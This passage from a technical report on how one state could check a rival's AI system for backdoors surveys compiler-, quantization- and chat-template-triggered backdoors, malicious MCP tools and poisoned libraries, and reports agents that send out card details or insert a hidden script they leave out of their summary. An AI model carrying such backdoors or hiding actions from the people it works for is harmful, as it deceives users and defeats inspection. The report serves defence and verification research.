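Suppose A accepts differences of up to 0.01 in any score. B's program could then raise one score by 0.01 and lower another by the same amount without failing the test. This changes which token the model picks only where the two leading scores are less than 0.02 apart. If the scores are that close once in every 200 tokens, a report of 2,000 tokens contains about ten places where B's program could change the next token.

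At most of those places, the choice would be harmless, such as between "also" and "too". But a near-tie could decide whether a suspicious job goes on the list. A could use more precise arithmetic for the comparison, which would shrink the rounding differences and allow a tighter tolerance. It could also send every close decision about a job to a human, and count how often these decisions favour each country, because rounding alone should not favour B's jobs over A's.

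### Weights that exploit rounding

The attacks described so far did not involve tampering with the weights. Chen and colleagues also showed that someone who controls only the weights can turn rounding differences into a backdoor. They prepared six small image classifiers that ignored the trigger before compilation. After an official, unmodified compiler compiled them, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer in at least 96 per cent of cases, and usually in all of them. Behaviour on ordinary pictures hardly changed.

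Four standard backdoor detectors found nothing unusual in the uncompiled models. Inspecting the compiler's source code would not have exposed the attack, because the compiler worked correctly. The attack also succeeded 99 per cent of the time on BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. Additional training on clean examples weakened the backdoors in three image classifiers but did not remove them.

Rounding can change a model's answers even if nobody planned it. Chen and colleagues examined 100 of the most downloaded image models on Hugging Face. For 31 of them, they found patterns that, when added to a picture, reliably changed the model's answer after compilation. These patterns covered large parts of the picture, so they would be awkward to use as triggers.

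In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to language models that write text. They used seven open models with one billion to eight billion parameters (roughly, weights). Their backdoor activates only when the input contains a particular token and the inference software is running in one of the faster modes that operators normally use. In the plain mode that an auditor might choose, the model behaves well even when the token is present.

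The models made either/or decisions in four kinds of task, including medical treatment and the use of tools by an AI agent. The attack's average success rate ranged from about 62 to 95 per cent, depending on the method used to speed up the model. The best of three defences reduced it to 2 per cent at most, although an attacker who knew about that defence might find a way around it. This is worrying for A because the attacker never touched the inference software. A could write all of that software itself and still trigger the backdoor by switching on a standard speed setting.

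### Conversion to lower precision

Many operators also *quantize* a model before using it, which means they shrink it by storing each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. A model with 70 billion weights then needs about 35 gigabytes of memory instead of 140, and usually runs faster. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so many different weights end up with the same value.

*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) distinguishes two ways to abuse this step. An attacker can tamper with the tool that converts the model, which A can avoid by using a clean tool. Or the attacker can prepare weights with a backdoor that the conversion itself activates, so that the model behaves well at full precision but badly after conversion, even if A uses a clean tool.

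Researchers first demonstrated such weights in image classifiers. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeats one of these experiments on small images and reports that the trigger worked more than 90 per cent of the time after conversion to 8 bits.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), by researchers at the University of Bologna, gives the clearest military example. The researchers prepared translation models that could confuse friend and foe. They measured no such errors at 16 bits, but after conversion to lower precision the models swapped the two in up to 85 per cent of cases. An army that tested only the original model would not find these errors before installing a compressed copy on its field equipment.

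A therefore has to repeat its tests on the converted model, at the precision it will use. It can also compare the answers of the two versions, which should differ only slightly. *ReQOR* (2026) proposes using the full-precision model as a reference to repair the converted one, without knowing what the backdoor does or whether there is one. This assumes the full-precision model behaves well, but B could have planted a second backdoor in it that works at every precision. And if B supplies only the 4-bit version, A has no original to compare it with.

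### Chip routines and the choice of the next token

A tampered chip routine could give a wrong result whenever its input is a certain number. In *Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bajcsy and Bros (2024) demonstrate this with a toy network that sorts dots into blue and orange. They train the network normally, save the clean weights, and then replace the *activation function*, a simple calculation that each unit applies to its total before passing it on. In one example, changing the eighth decimal place of a dot's position changes the network's answer from a confident "blue" to a confident "orange".

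A verifier can test some of these routines on every possible input, which is true of few other parts of an AI system. An activation function usually takes one number and returns another. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, and a 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion, which an ordinary computer can still work through. A could compare every result with the output of its own simple version of the routine. This test could miss a backdoor that also depends on something else, such as the date, so A would still want to read the code. Routines that multiply whole tables of numbers have far too many possible inputs to test this way. Chip makers also often keep the source code of their fastest routines secret.

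The last step is to choose the next token. Many systems choose at random, weighted by the scores, which makes the text more varied than always taking the highest-scoring token. A planted change could rig the random numbers or ignore the scores under certain conditions. It would appear in the source code of the small program that makes the choice, and nowhere in the weights. A can easily check for such a change by recording the scores and random numbers and recalculating every choice exactly. For a job such as screening logs, where variety has no value, A can set the software to take the highest-scoring token every time.

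### If A writes its own software

A country that holds the weights can best defend itself by running them with its own software. The basic program can be short. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published one that runs Meta's Llama 2 models in about 700 lines of the programming language C. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour could finish it in an afternoon. But such a program is slow. Software that runs a very large model quickly on many chips is much longer and depends on compilers and chip routines that A may not have written.

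A can use its program to check B's, but replacing B's is safer. If A only compares the two programs on a sample of old job logs, it will find bugs and crude tampering but miss a backdoor like ImpNet's, because the trigger isn't in the sample. Comparing them on every real request would expose a software backdoor when B used it, provided the effect exceeded the tolerance, but A would then have to run its own program all the time anyway. If A checked a random 5 per cent of requests to save money, a backdoor that B needed only once would go undetected 95 per cent of the time.

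| Where the backdoor sits | Where inspectors could find it | What happens if A runs its own software |
|---|---|---|
| Code inside the model file | In the file, beside the weights | Removed, if A's program reads only the numbers |
| The model definition | In its source or the compiled graph | Removed, if A writes the definition itself |
| The compiler or conversion tool | In the tool, or with difficulty in its output | Removed, if A's own tools are clean |
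| Weights that react to rounding or conversion | In the behaviour of the model as A will run it | Remains |
| Weights that react only to an input | In the weights or the model's behaviour | Remains |
| The chip and its routines | In the routines' code or the chip's circuits | Remains, if A uses the same chip and routines |

The comparison can't reveal an ordinary backdoor in the weights, because two uncompromised programs will both reproduce it and give matching scores. The two programs must also be independent, since a shared library from one chip maker could put the same backdoor in both.

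A has better options against weights that exploit rounding. It can choose one compiler, chip and precision, test the model with exactly that setup, and repeat the tests after every software update. It can also wait to choose until B has handed over the weights, so that B has to guess. Chen and colleagues prepared one image classifier for a single combination of compiler and processor. The trigger worked in 99.8 per cent of cases there and in about 11 per cent elsewhere, which is close to chance with ten possible answers. But secrecy is not a complete defence, because another of their classifiers, also prepared for one combination, responded to the trigger in all the others they tried. Wang and colleagues also found that their backdoors often carried over to a different inference program, although the success rate varied a lot.

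#### When B keeps its code secret

All of this assumes that A has the weights and knows the network's architecture. B may not want to reveal either, because a leading model's design and the techniques that make it cheaper to run are valuable. If B sends only a compiled program, A has to search machine instructions for a backdoor, which Clifford and colleagues found difficult. If A can only use the model remotely, it can't inspect even those instructions.

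A would also have no independent program to compare against, so it couldn't work out how much the scores should vary. B could explain any odd result as rounding or as a side effect of a confidential speed improvement, and A couldn't test that explanation.

As a compromise, B could disclose the network's design as a mathematical definition and keep secret the code that makes it run fast. A's engineers could then write a slow program from the definition and compare its scores with those from B's program. But A's program would need the weights to calculate anything, so B would have to let a rival's software run on its most valuable file.

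## Can an agent's prompts, tools and memory hide a backdoor?

An agent can have a backdoor even if its model does not. Suppose A has found nothing wrong with the screening model's weights and runs them on software it wrote itself. Anyone who can alter the text that the scaffolding gives the model, or the programs that act on the model's output, can still plant hidden behaviour in the agent. Inspectors have an advantage here because people can read most of the scaffolding.

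### Harmful code and harmful text

Some hidden instructions are ordinary malicious code. A tool that compares two files might also send both to an outside address. A source review can find code like this, and a test on an isolated machine can reveal the outgoing traffic. Comparing hashes then shows whether anyone has changed the program since the review.

Others are plain sentences, such as a line in the scaffolding that tells the model to treat jobs with a certain prefix as routine maintenance. A malware scanner will find nothing wrong with that line because no computer executes it, but the model may obey it. *MCPGuard* (2025) contrasts the signatures, hashes and isolated test runs that protect ordinary software with attacks that depend on how a model interprets text. A hash would still show that someone had changed the line after the inspection, but not whether it was harmful to begin with.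 Even a careful reader might think the maintenance rule sensible, unless they realised that B chooses the prefixes.

| Part of the agent | Who can change it | When | Would a hash from the inspection reveal the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Whoever publishes or repackages the model file, or the operator | Before delivery or at any update | Yes, if the hash covers the template as well as the weights |
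| System prompt | The operator | At any time | Yes, if inspectors can see the prompt in use |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's developer | At any update, or at each connection to a remote tool | Yes, if the agent checks the hash every time it loads the description |
| Tool code | The developer, or a thief with the developer's password | At any update | Yes, for code on the inspected machine |
| Retrieved documents | Whoever writes them | Before or during use | Not for documents that arrive later |
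| Stored memory | The agent, and indirectly anyone whose text it reads | During use | No, because memory is supposed to change |
| Linking program | Its developers and those of every library it uses | At any update | Yes, if the hash covers every library |
| Remote services | The company that runs them | At any moment | No |

### The chat template

The chat template is a small program that puts the conversation into the format the model learned during training. Publishers often pack it into the same file as the weights, and inference software runs it on every request. If A runs B's model on its own software but uses the template that came with the model, A is still running some of B's code.

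Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested 18 models from seven families with altered chat templates and unchanged weights. The templates added a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contained a certain ordinary phrase. Without the phrase, the model received the same text as before, so tests that didn't include it could not have shown any difference. With the phrase, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 to 15 per cent, and the wrong answers were fluent and plausible. Three of the models were tested with four inference programs and gave similar results in all of them.

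The team then tried the method on agents. In all four trials in which a shopping agent reached a checkout page, it sent the customer's card details to an outside server and then completed the purchase as usual. A coding agent added a hidden script to a web application and didn't mention it in its summary. These trials were few, but the team also ran several thousand on standard sets of agent tasks. On one set, two models followed the hidden instruction in 61 and 69 per cent of the triggered runs, and a third did so in 19 per cent. Without the trigger, the rate stayed below 1 per cent. *BadTemplate* (2026), by a different team, describes a similar attack.

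Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, and the site's automatic security scans did not flag them. The researchers later removed the models. They told Hugging Face and another company about the problem, but neither had promised a fix by the time the paper appeared.

Inspectors can still find a template backdoor far more easily than one in the weights. It is fewer than ten lines of readable text, and a line-by-line comparison with the developer's official template would reveal it. But many operators edit their templates for good reasons, so the comparison also produces false alarms. A careful attacker can also disguise the added lines. If B is the developer, the official template may contain the backdoor. A's best option is to write its own template from a description of the format.

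A small team could also read every template in the public files. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted about 180,000 collections of models in GGUF, a common format for compressed models, but they contained only 3,130 different templates.

### System prompts and tool descriptions

The *system prompt* contains the operator's standing instructions to the model. Fogel and colleagues cite earlier work in which someone who controlled a deployment could persistently change a model's behaviour by editing only this prompt. If A runs the screening system, it can write the prompt. In case (b), B is the operator and could show inspectors one prompt and later use another.

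Tool descriptions are harder to control because they often come from outsiders. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting models to tools. A program called an MCP server provides tools with descriptions, which the agent adds to the text the model reads.

A tool's description can affect a model even if the model never uses that tool. *MCPXKIT* (2025) explains that the description of one tool can change how an agent uses another. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) says misleading descriptions can make an agent choose the wrong tool. Inspectors also need to check the exact characters that reach the model, not just the text they see on a screen, because hidden instructions may use characters that take up no visible space (*MCPThreatHive*, 2026).

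It is hard to say how common harmful descriptions are. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that a scanner flagged 47 of 414 MCP servers for possible hidden instructions, but these warnings were not confirmed as attacks. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) manually checked 294 warnings about other weaknesses and judged 44 per cent false. He used a different scanner, so his figure doesn't give an error rate for the 47, but it is a reason not to count them all as attacks.

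### A tool that changed after its release

In September 2025, postmark-mcp, a tool that let AI agents send mail through the email company Postmark, began secretly copying its users' emails to an outside address. Postmark, which was not involved with the tool, says an impersonator built trust over 15 versions and added the backdoor in version 1.0.16. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) compared version 1.0.15 with the last known release and found one notable difference, a line that added the hidden recipient.

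The security company Koi discovered the backdoor when its monitoring software flagged a change in the tool's behaviour. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 300 organisations were using the tool. The tool behaved well for about two days before it turned malicious, though Koi wrote that a tool like this can behave well for months first. Snyk dates the first version to 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the malicious one to 17 September. The package had disappeared from the public registry by 25 September, so discovery took eight days at most. Copies already installed kept forwarding mail.

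If inspectors had approved a hash of the files in version 1.0.15, the malicious version 1.0.16 would have failed the check. If they had approved "postmark-mcp" by name, their approval would have covered the malicious version too. Snyk classes the case as a backdoor in code, not an attack through prompts, so a review of the new version could also have found it.

The tool was crude, though, because it copied every email and needed no trigger. Anyone who examined the outgoing mail could have noticed. A state would more likely copy only the few messages it wanted. Attackers can also produce malicious tools in bulk. *MalTool* (2026) describes a system in which a coding model writes such tools until each one works and differs in structure from the others. A scanner that searches for known malicious code would struggle to detect them.

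Agents can also install *skills*, add-on packages that help them with particular tasks. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites a Koi report on 341 malicious skills. A harmful skill in a shared registry can reach every agent that installs skills automatically. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that checking the hashes of a skill's software components won't reveal what the skill's text makes the model do.

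### Documents and memory

Agents also read material that didn't exist when inspectors approved the system. The screening model reads job logs, and B writes half of them. B could fill a log's comment field with a sentence that the model treats as an instruction. Fogel and colleagues note that models can't reliably distinguish real instructions from text in documents or tool output.

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested 18 models, including as part of agents that look up answers in a collection of documents. The attacker only had to alter one document and wait for an innocent user to ask a question that made the agent retrieve it. B wouldn't have to wait for such a question, since the agent's job is to read B's logs.

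B could have written the harmful sentence before submitting the log, and a hash would prove only that B hadn't changed the log afterward. Removing all free text is safer. A program could pass on only times, chip counts and power readings, and replace each job name with a random number, which would also block a trigger hidden in the name. But the model could then no longer read the comments in which honest engineers explain odd readings, so it would flag more innocent jobs.

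Memory makes the problem last longer. If a log leads the agent to save a note that the electricity meter in hall 7 is faulty, that note can distort its reports for months, even if nobody opens the log again. Inspectors can't detect this with a hash because the memory normally changes every day. *Agents of Chaos* lists 2026 research on detecting poisoned memories and tracing their origins. For the screening agent, it would be simpler to erase the memory after every session and let officials keep their own notes. But the agent would then raise the same question about a job every week, even if B had already answered it.

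### The linking program and its libraries

The linking program decides which model receives a request and which tool runs. Developers rarely write all of it, because they use libraries, which depend on other libraries. A change to any of these libraries can alter the agent.

LiteLLM is a library that lets a program use models from many providers. On 24 March 2026, someone published two altered versions of it on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. The altered versions stole passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), people downloaded them more than 119,000 times. The first warning came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the package about 2 hours and 30 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the exposure lasted only about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably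 more reliable because PyPI received the upload and imposed the block itself.

The quick discovery was partly luck. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that a bug made the malware start endless copies of itself until one of the company's computers crashed. The library had been installed there automatically because a code editor plug-in depended on it. Without the bug, the malware could have run unnoticed for longer.

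LiteLLM's developers believe that the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they used to check their own software. The attacker uploaded the altered versions directly to PyPI, so a reviewer who read only LiteLLM's public source code would have found nothing. Huawei's inspectors needed to match source code to binaries for the same reason. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations automatically fetched the latest version. LiteLLM's official ready-made package was not affected because it specified which versions of its components to use.

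Some agents also send their requests through a *router*, an intermediary that forwards them to one of several models. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that a router handles every prompt, answer and tool call in readable form, so it can change a tool call after the model has written it, and the agent will run the changed version. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites researchers who found routers in real use that could tamper with tool calls or steal secrets. If A runs the router on its own machines, it can inspect the code and check its hash. If another company runs the router, A is relying on another remote service.

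### When a remote service changes its replies

Suppose A and B have approved every file in the sealed room, including the weights, inference software, template, prompts and tools. The agent needs each chip's normal power draw to interpret the electricity readings. B's chip maker provides this information through a remote service, and the two states allow one connection out of the room to reach it. The approved tool is a few lines of code that send a chip's serial number and return the reply.

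During the inspection, the service gives the power draw as 400 watts for a chip that answers users' requests and 700 watts for one that trains a model. Three months later, B starts training a forbidden model on 10,000 chips in one hall, which together draw 7 megawatts. B declares that the chips are only answering requests, so the agent should calculate an expected draw of 4 megawatts and report the difference. But the service now gives 690 watts as the normal figure for answering requests for serial numbers from that hall. The agent therefore calculates 6.9 megawatts, which is close to the actual draw, and leaves the hall off its list.

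Nearly every check still passes:

- The hashes of the weights, software, template, prompts and tool match, because nobody has changed any of them.
- A scan of the tool finds no malicious code.
- The connection log shows only permitted requests to the permitted address.
- If inspectors rerun the model on the recorded text, they get the same report, because the text already contains the false figure.
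- If they query the service about chips in other halls, they get honest answers.

The model has reasoned correctly from a false number. The backdoor is in a computer outside the room and is triggered by a range of serial numbers. Any mathematical proof about the agent would have to leave that computer out. A would first have to suspect the service, but it could then expose the false replies by comparing each one with the reply the service gave for the same chip during the inspection, or by measuring a few chips itself.

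*MCP-38* (2026) describes a similar sequence, in which an MCP server passes review and later changes its descriptions, code or address. According to the paper, current agent software doesn't alert users to changes in a tool's definition.

Kraishan measured how often servers change in his census of the public MCP registry, which listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1 per cent had changed what they advertised, and 40.6 per cent had done so silently, for example by rewriting a description while keeping the same identifiers. Closer to the invented case, 370 servers, or 4.2 per cent, kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan didn't show that any of these changes were malicious, and a company may move its server for innocent reasons. His figures also miss some important changes, because the registry doesn't record tools'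 definitions or replies.

### What the remedies cost

#### Fixed versions

A can record the hash of every approved file and refuse to run anything else. A version number is weaker protection because files can be added to a release after it is published. The software blogger Willison (2026) reported that in July 2026 PyPI stopped accepting new files for releases more than 14 days old. Before then, someone with a stolen password could have added a malicious file to an old, trusted release, although PyPI knew of no such case.

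A frozen agent goes out of date and misses security fixes. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tracked a set of MCP tools and found that developers had changed or removed 54.6 per cent of the original tools by the latest versions. As a compromise, PyPI suggests that users wait a few days before installing a new version, except for urgent fixes. A three-day wait would have stopped the LiteLLM attack but might not have stopped postmark-mcp. Waiting also relies on other users finding the problem first, which won't happen if B's backdoor affects only A.

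#### No remote services

In the invented example, A and B could copy the chip maker's table into the sealed room and check it once. This would take little effort because the power draw of an existing chip rarely changes. A local copy would also make the agent more dependable. *MCPEvol-Bench* found that the share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 per cent in 12 weeks, and *Exposed by Design* confirmed 464 servers but could not find 193 of them three days later. But a local copy works poorly when the agent needs current information, such as today's satellite images.

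#### Few permissions

The screening agent needs to read two sets of files and write a list of jobs. If the agent can't send email or open other connections, a tool like postmark-mcp can't pass on what it steals. But the false power figure would still work, because it affects the list the agent is allowed to write.

Telling the model to ignore suspicious instructions is a poor substitute for removing permissions. In one test by Fogel and colleagues, such a defence cut the success rate of a hidden instruction from 83 to 36 per cent, but the agent then failed all of its ordinary tasks.

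#### Approval of the whole scaffold

Even with a list of approved models, B could put one into an agent that nobody has inspected. A chatbot that can only answer questions becomes a different system once it can run programs. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* outlines a technical system for monitoring a rival's data centres, which could check that they run only approved models and scaffolds. The paper leaves the rules to negotiators but gives examples. They might require approval of AI systems before use, even if a developer uses them only internally, or have developers lodge commitments (binding fingerprints) to both models and scaffolding. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and invites experts to find mistakes.

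The main drawback is that approval would delay changes to prompts and tools that developers can otherwise make in minutes. An agent with 20 tools that each change once a month would need 240 approvals a year. Inspectors should also retest the whole agent each time, because the description of one tool can affect how the agent uses another. B may also object, because its prompts and tools can be trade secrets.

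Software can do part of this work. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which tracked MCP servers for 89 days, recommends tying each approval to the exact content, so that any change cancels the approval. It also recommends checking every server regularly, because checking only those that changed often in the past misses too many new changes. *ETDI* (2025) proposes definitions that let an agent confirm who issued a tool. That would stop impostors like the publisher of postmark-mcp, but B could still issue a harmful tool under its own name.

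A list of approved files can't include a remote service's future replies or what an agent will later store in its memory. The screening agent can do without remote services and memory because it has one narrow job, but a general assistant for officials would be much less useful without them.

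## Can inspection of the weights prove that a model is clean?

If A writes its own inference software, template and tools, the weights are the main thing it still takes from B. Theorists have proved that for some kinds of model, no practical amount of study would show whether the weights contain a backdoor, assuming certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. No such theorem covers ordinary large language models, but nobody has a method for proving that one is clean.

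### What "undetectable" means

Later work uses the definition in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The paper considers a *classifier*, a model that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a job log looks suspicious. An honest trainer follows a known training method, while a dishonest trainer follows a different one that produces both a classifier and a secret key. With the key, the dishonest trainer can reverse the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly.

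Suppose a referee tosses a coin to decide whether to give an inspector an honest classifier or one with a backdoor, and the inspector must say which it is. An inspector who guesses will be right half the time. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient inspector can do noticeably better. An inspector is efficient if the time they need grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. An inspector with unlimited time might still succeed, just as a codebreaker could by trying every key.

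By this definition, a backdoor is undetectable only relative to a particular honest training method. The altered classifier must also be as accurate as an honest one on ordinary inputs, because otherwise an accuracy test would distinguish them.

### If A can only query the model

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient inspector with only black-box access can find even one input on which the altered and original versions differ. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoor's triggers work like these signatures, so finding one would in effect mean forging a signature. Without the key, even someone who has seen many triggers can't make a new one.

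This theorem shows that if A uses B's model over a network, no set of test questions can prove that the model is clean, however well A chooses them. The number of possible prompts alone doesn't show this, because it leaves open the possibility of a clever shortcut. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the backdoor would stay hidden from someone with the weights, who might notice that part of the network checks signatures.

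### If A has the weights

Hiding a backdoor from an inspector with white-box access is harder. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof that it is possible covers only two simple training methods: random Fourier features, and a method that produces small networks with a single hidden layer. Both begin with a large table of random numbers. A dishonest trainer uses the correct data and follows every step of the method, but draws the random numbers in a subtly different way. Even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers, the inspector can't tell the difference.

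The proof for random Fourier features assumes that nobody can efficiently find a certain faint pattern hidden in random-looking data. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the difficulty of related problems. The proof for single-layer networks makes a similar assumption about a different hidden pattern.

These backdoors may be of little use to B, though. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that in the random Fourier features case, someone without the key can efficiently fool the classifier with even better inputs than the backdoor provides, so the backdoor would give B no advantage over other attackers.

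#### A backdoor that even unlimited time would not reveal

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for networks with many layers. It holds when the first layer is a fixed table of random numbers that compresses the input, the later layers do not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

The backdoor also differs in kind, since it lets the trainer take any input and find a very different one that the model treats as almost the same. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that such pairs could cause a sensitive system to miss something it should report.

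Even an inspector with unlimited computing time would do only slightly better than guessing. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, the inspector's advantage is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. With *n* = 10,000 and *m* = 100, the advantage is 0.1, so the inspector would be right at most about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

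This is possible because honestly trained models of this type also contain such pairs of inputs. Nobody can find them efficiently, but a trainer who planted a pair already knows it. A clean model and a backdoored one therefore differ mostly in what B knows. The same file of weights could have come from either kind of training, so studying the file alone could not show which one produced it.

So far, the result has little practical application. The team has tested it only in a basic experiment on small images of clothing, and large language models don't normally keep a random first layer fixed while the rest of the network is trained. Bogdanov and colleagues also mention two other 2026 papers that bring hidden backdoors closer to practical image classifiers, but with weaker guarantees that the backdoors can't be detected.

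#### Checking the training instead

All of these white-box backdoors depend on random numbers that the trainer controls. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that several parties could generate the numbers together, so that no single party can rig them. The trainer could then prove that it had carried out the training correctly. A and B could do this for a shared model, as in case (c), but the proof would take B considerably more work than the training itself. It would also help only if B supplied the computing power and nothing else. If B also chose the training method and the data, it could use those choices to plant a backdoor and still prove that it had followed its plan.

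Two remedies that take less work can also fail. A could train the model a little further to try to disrupt a backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can survive this. A could also add random noise to each input, but this works only if A knows roughly how much a trigger changes an input, and B could prepare a trigger that needs a larger change than A expects.

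### Obfuscated models

A developer who hands over weights also gives away trade secrets. The developer could protect them with *obfuscation*, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, prove that obfuscation can also hide a backdoor. Their result covers any training method, as long as the developer obfuscates the finished network. Even an inspector with the complete obfuscated network can't efficiently tell whether it has a backdoor.

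The extra assumption is that *indistinguishability obfuscation* exists. If two programs always give the same answers, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a version obfuscated in this way came from. Cryptographers have proposed ways to achieve this, based on problems they have studied for years. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also assume a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text, because a trigger in text can't be a tiny change to a number.

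Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far too inefficient to use. The theorem also compares an obfuscated model that has a backdoor with an obfuscated model that doesn't, and it doesn't show that either would look like an ordinary network. A can therefore avoid the problem by refusing obfuscated models, if B agrees to supply another kind.

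### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their approach comes from research in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, keeping only the last two digits of each result, but gives wrong answers to a random 15 per cent of questions. To find 37 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 21, and asks the program for 37 + 21 and 45 − 21. The user then asks it to add the results, 58 and 24, which gives 82. The program never receives the original question, so a wrong answer planted for that question does no harm. All three answers are correct about 61 per cent of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). If the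 user repeats the process with new random numbers, the correct total will almost certainly win a majority vote.

The same idea works for an AI model if the true answers follow a pattern that connects each question to other, random-looking ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove this for tasks whose true answers are close to one of the following:

- a linear function, in which each input is multiplied by a fixed number and the results are added;
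- a polynomial, which can also multiply inputs together;
- a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class of yes-or-no rules that includes short decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs.

For the first two, A gets a safe answer to one question at a time, and for the third it gets a whole clean model. A only needs to query B's model. The proof assumes that the model is accurate, which A can test, but assumes nothing else about how B built it. The cleaned answers are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not B planted a backdoor.

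Part of the screening work fits this description. The energy a job should use is roughly the number of chips times the power per chip times the hours, which is a polynomial, but A can calculate that without B's model. A wants the model to read engineers' comments and notice odd combinations of facts, and nobody knows a simple formula that comes close to the right answers for those tasks. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day protect real models.

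### Spotting the trigger as it arrives

A could also leave open whether the model has a backdoor and ask only whether the log it is about to process is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean classifier and the kind of inputs it will receive.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
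3. The attacker creates an altered classifier that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from the clean one on at most a tiny fraction, ε, of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean classifier with an ordinary input or the altered one with its trigger, and must say which.

The defender can train many new classifiers, each on a small sample of the suspect classifier's answers. Most samples will be too small to include any altered answers. The new classifiers then vote on the input in question. If their vote differs from the suspect classifier's answer, the input is probably the trigger.

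Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which this type of classifier could produce every possible pattern of answers. A more flexible type has a higher *d*, which makes a backdoor easier to hide.

If computing time is limited, the defender can still win with any type of classifier that a program can efficiently learn from examples. For some types, defence is easier than learning. A decision tree, for example, classifies an input by applying a series of tests. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check whether the input went through unusually many tests, because a rule for one special case takes many tests to reach.

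However, the defender loses if the attacker may use any program of moderate size, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation and some other basic cryptographic tools exist. Neural networks can simulate such programs, so the result applies to networks in general, though perhaps not to the kind that ordinary training produces.

The positive results also depend on the trigger being chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the defender could not tell which of the two classifiers was the original, and Christiano and colleagues say that defence would be impossible. B would choose its own trigger, such as a job name that it plans to use.

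### When installing a backdoor means learning it

The most encouraging recent result for inspectors concerns backdoors installed through poisoned training data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that if a trigger rule enters a model only through the labels of the training examples, it can't be both easy for the attacker to use and impossible for a defender to work out.

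Suppose B wants the screening model to ignore every log that satisfies a secret rule. B prepares thousands of logs, pairs those that satisfy the rule with the answer "nothing unusual", and pairs the others with accurate answers. For the backdoor to be useful, the trained model must also react correctly to logs that weren't among the examples. Training must therefore use the labelled examples to produce a model that can recognise whether a new log satisfies the rule. That is what learning a rule means, so Kaneko concludes that installing the backdoor is a form of learning.

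If A had the same number of labelled examples, it could run the same training process and learn the rule about as accurately as B's model did. A could then use its copy of the rule to block triggers. If a rule is too hard for any efficient program to learn from examples, B's training can't install it either. Hiding a secret key in the rule doesn't help B, because the key can affect the weights only through the same labels.

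Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger rule depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models learned to recognise triggers with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy after training on 10,000 of them. The defender's copies reached 85 to 93 per cent. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sides stayed at about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but could not recognise new triggers. Three published attacks that hide triggers in grammar, writing style or word statistics gave similar results, and the two sides' accuracy in these tests never differed by more than two percentage points.

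#### What a hostile state would do

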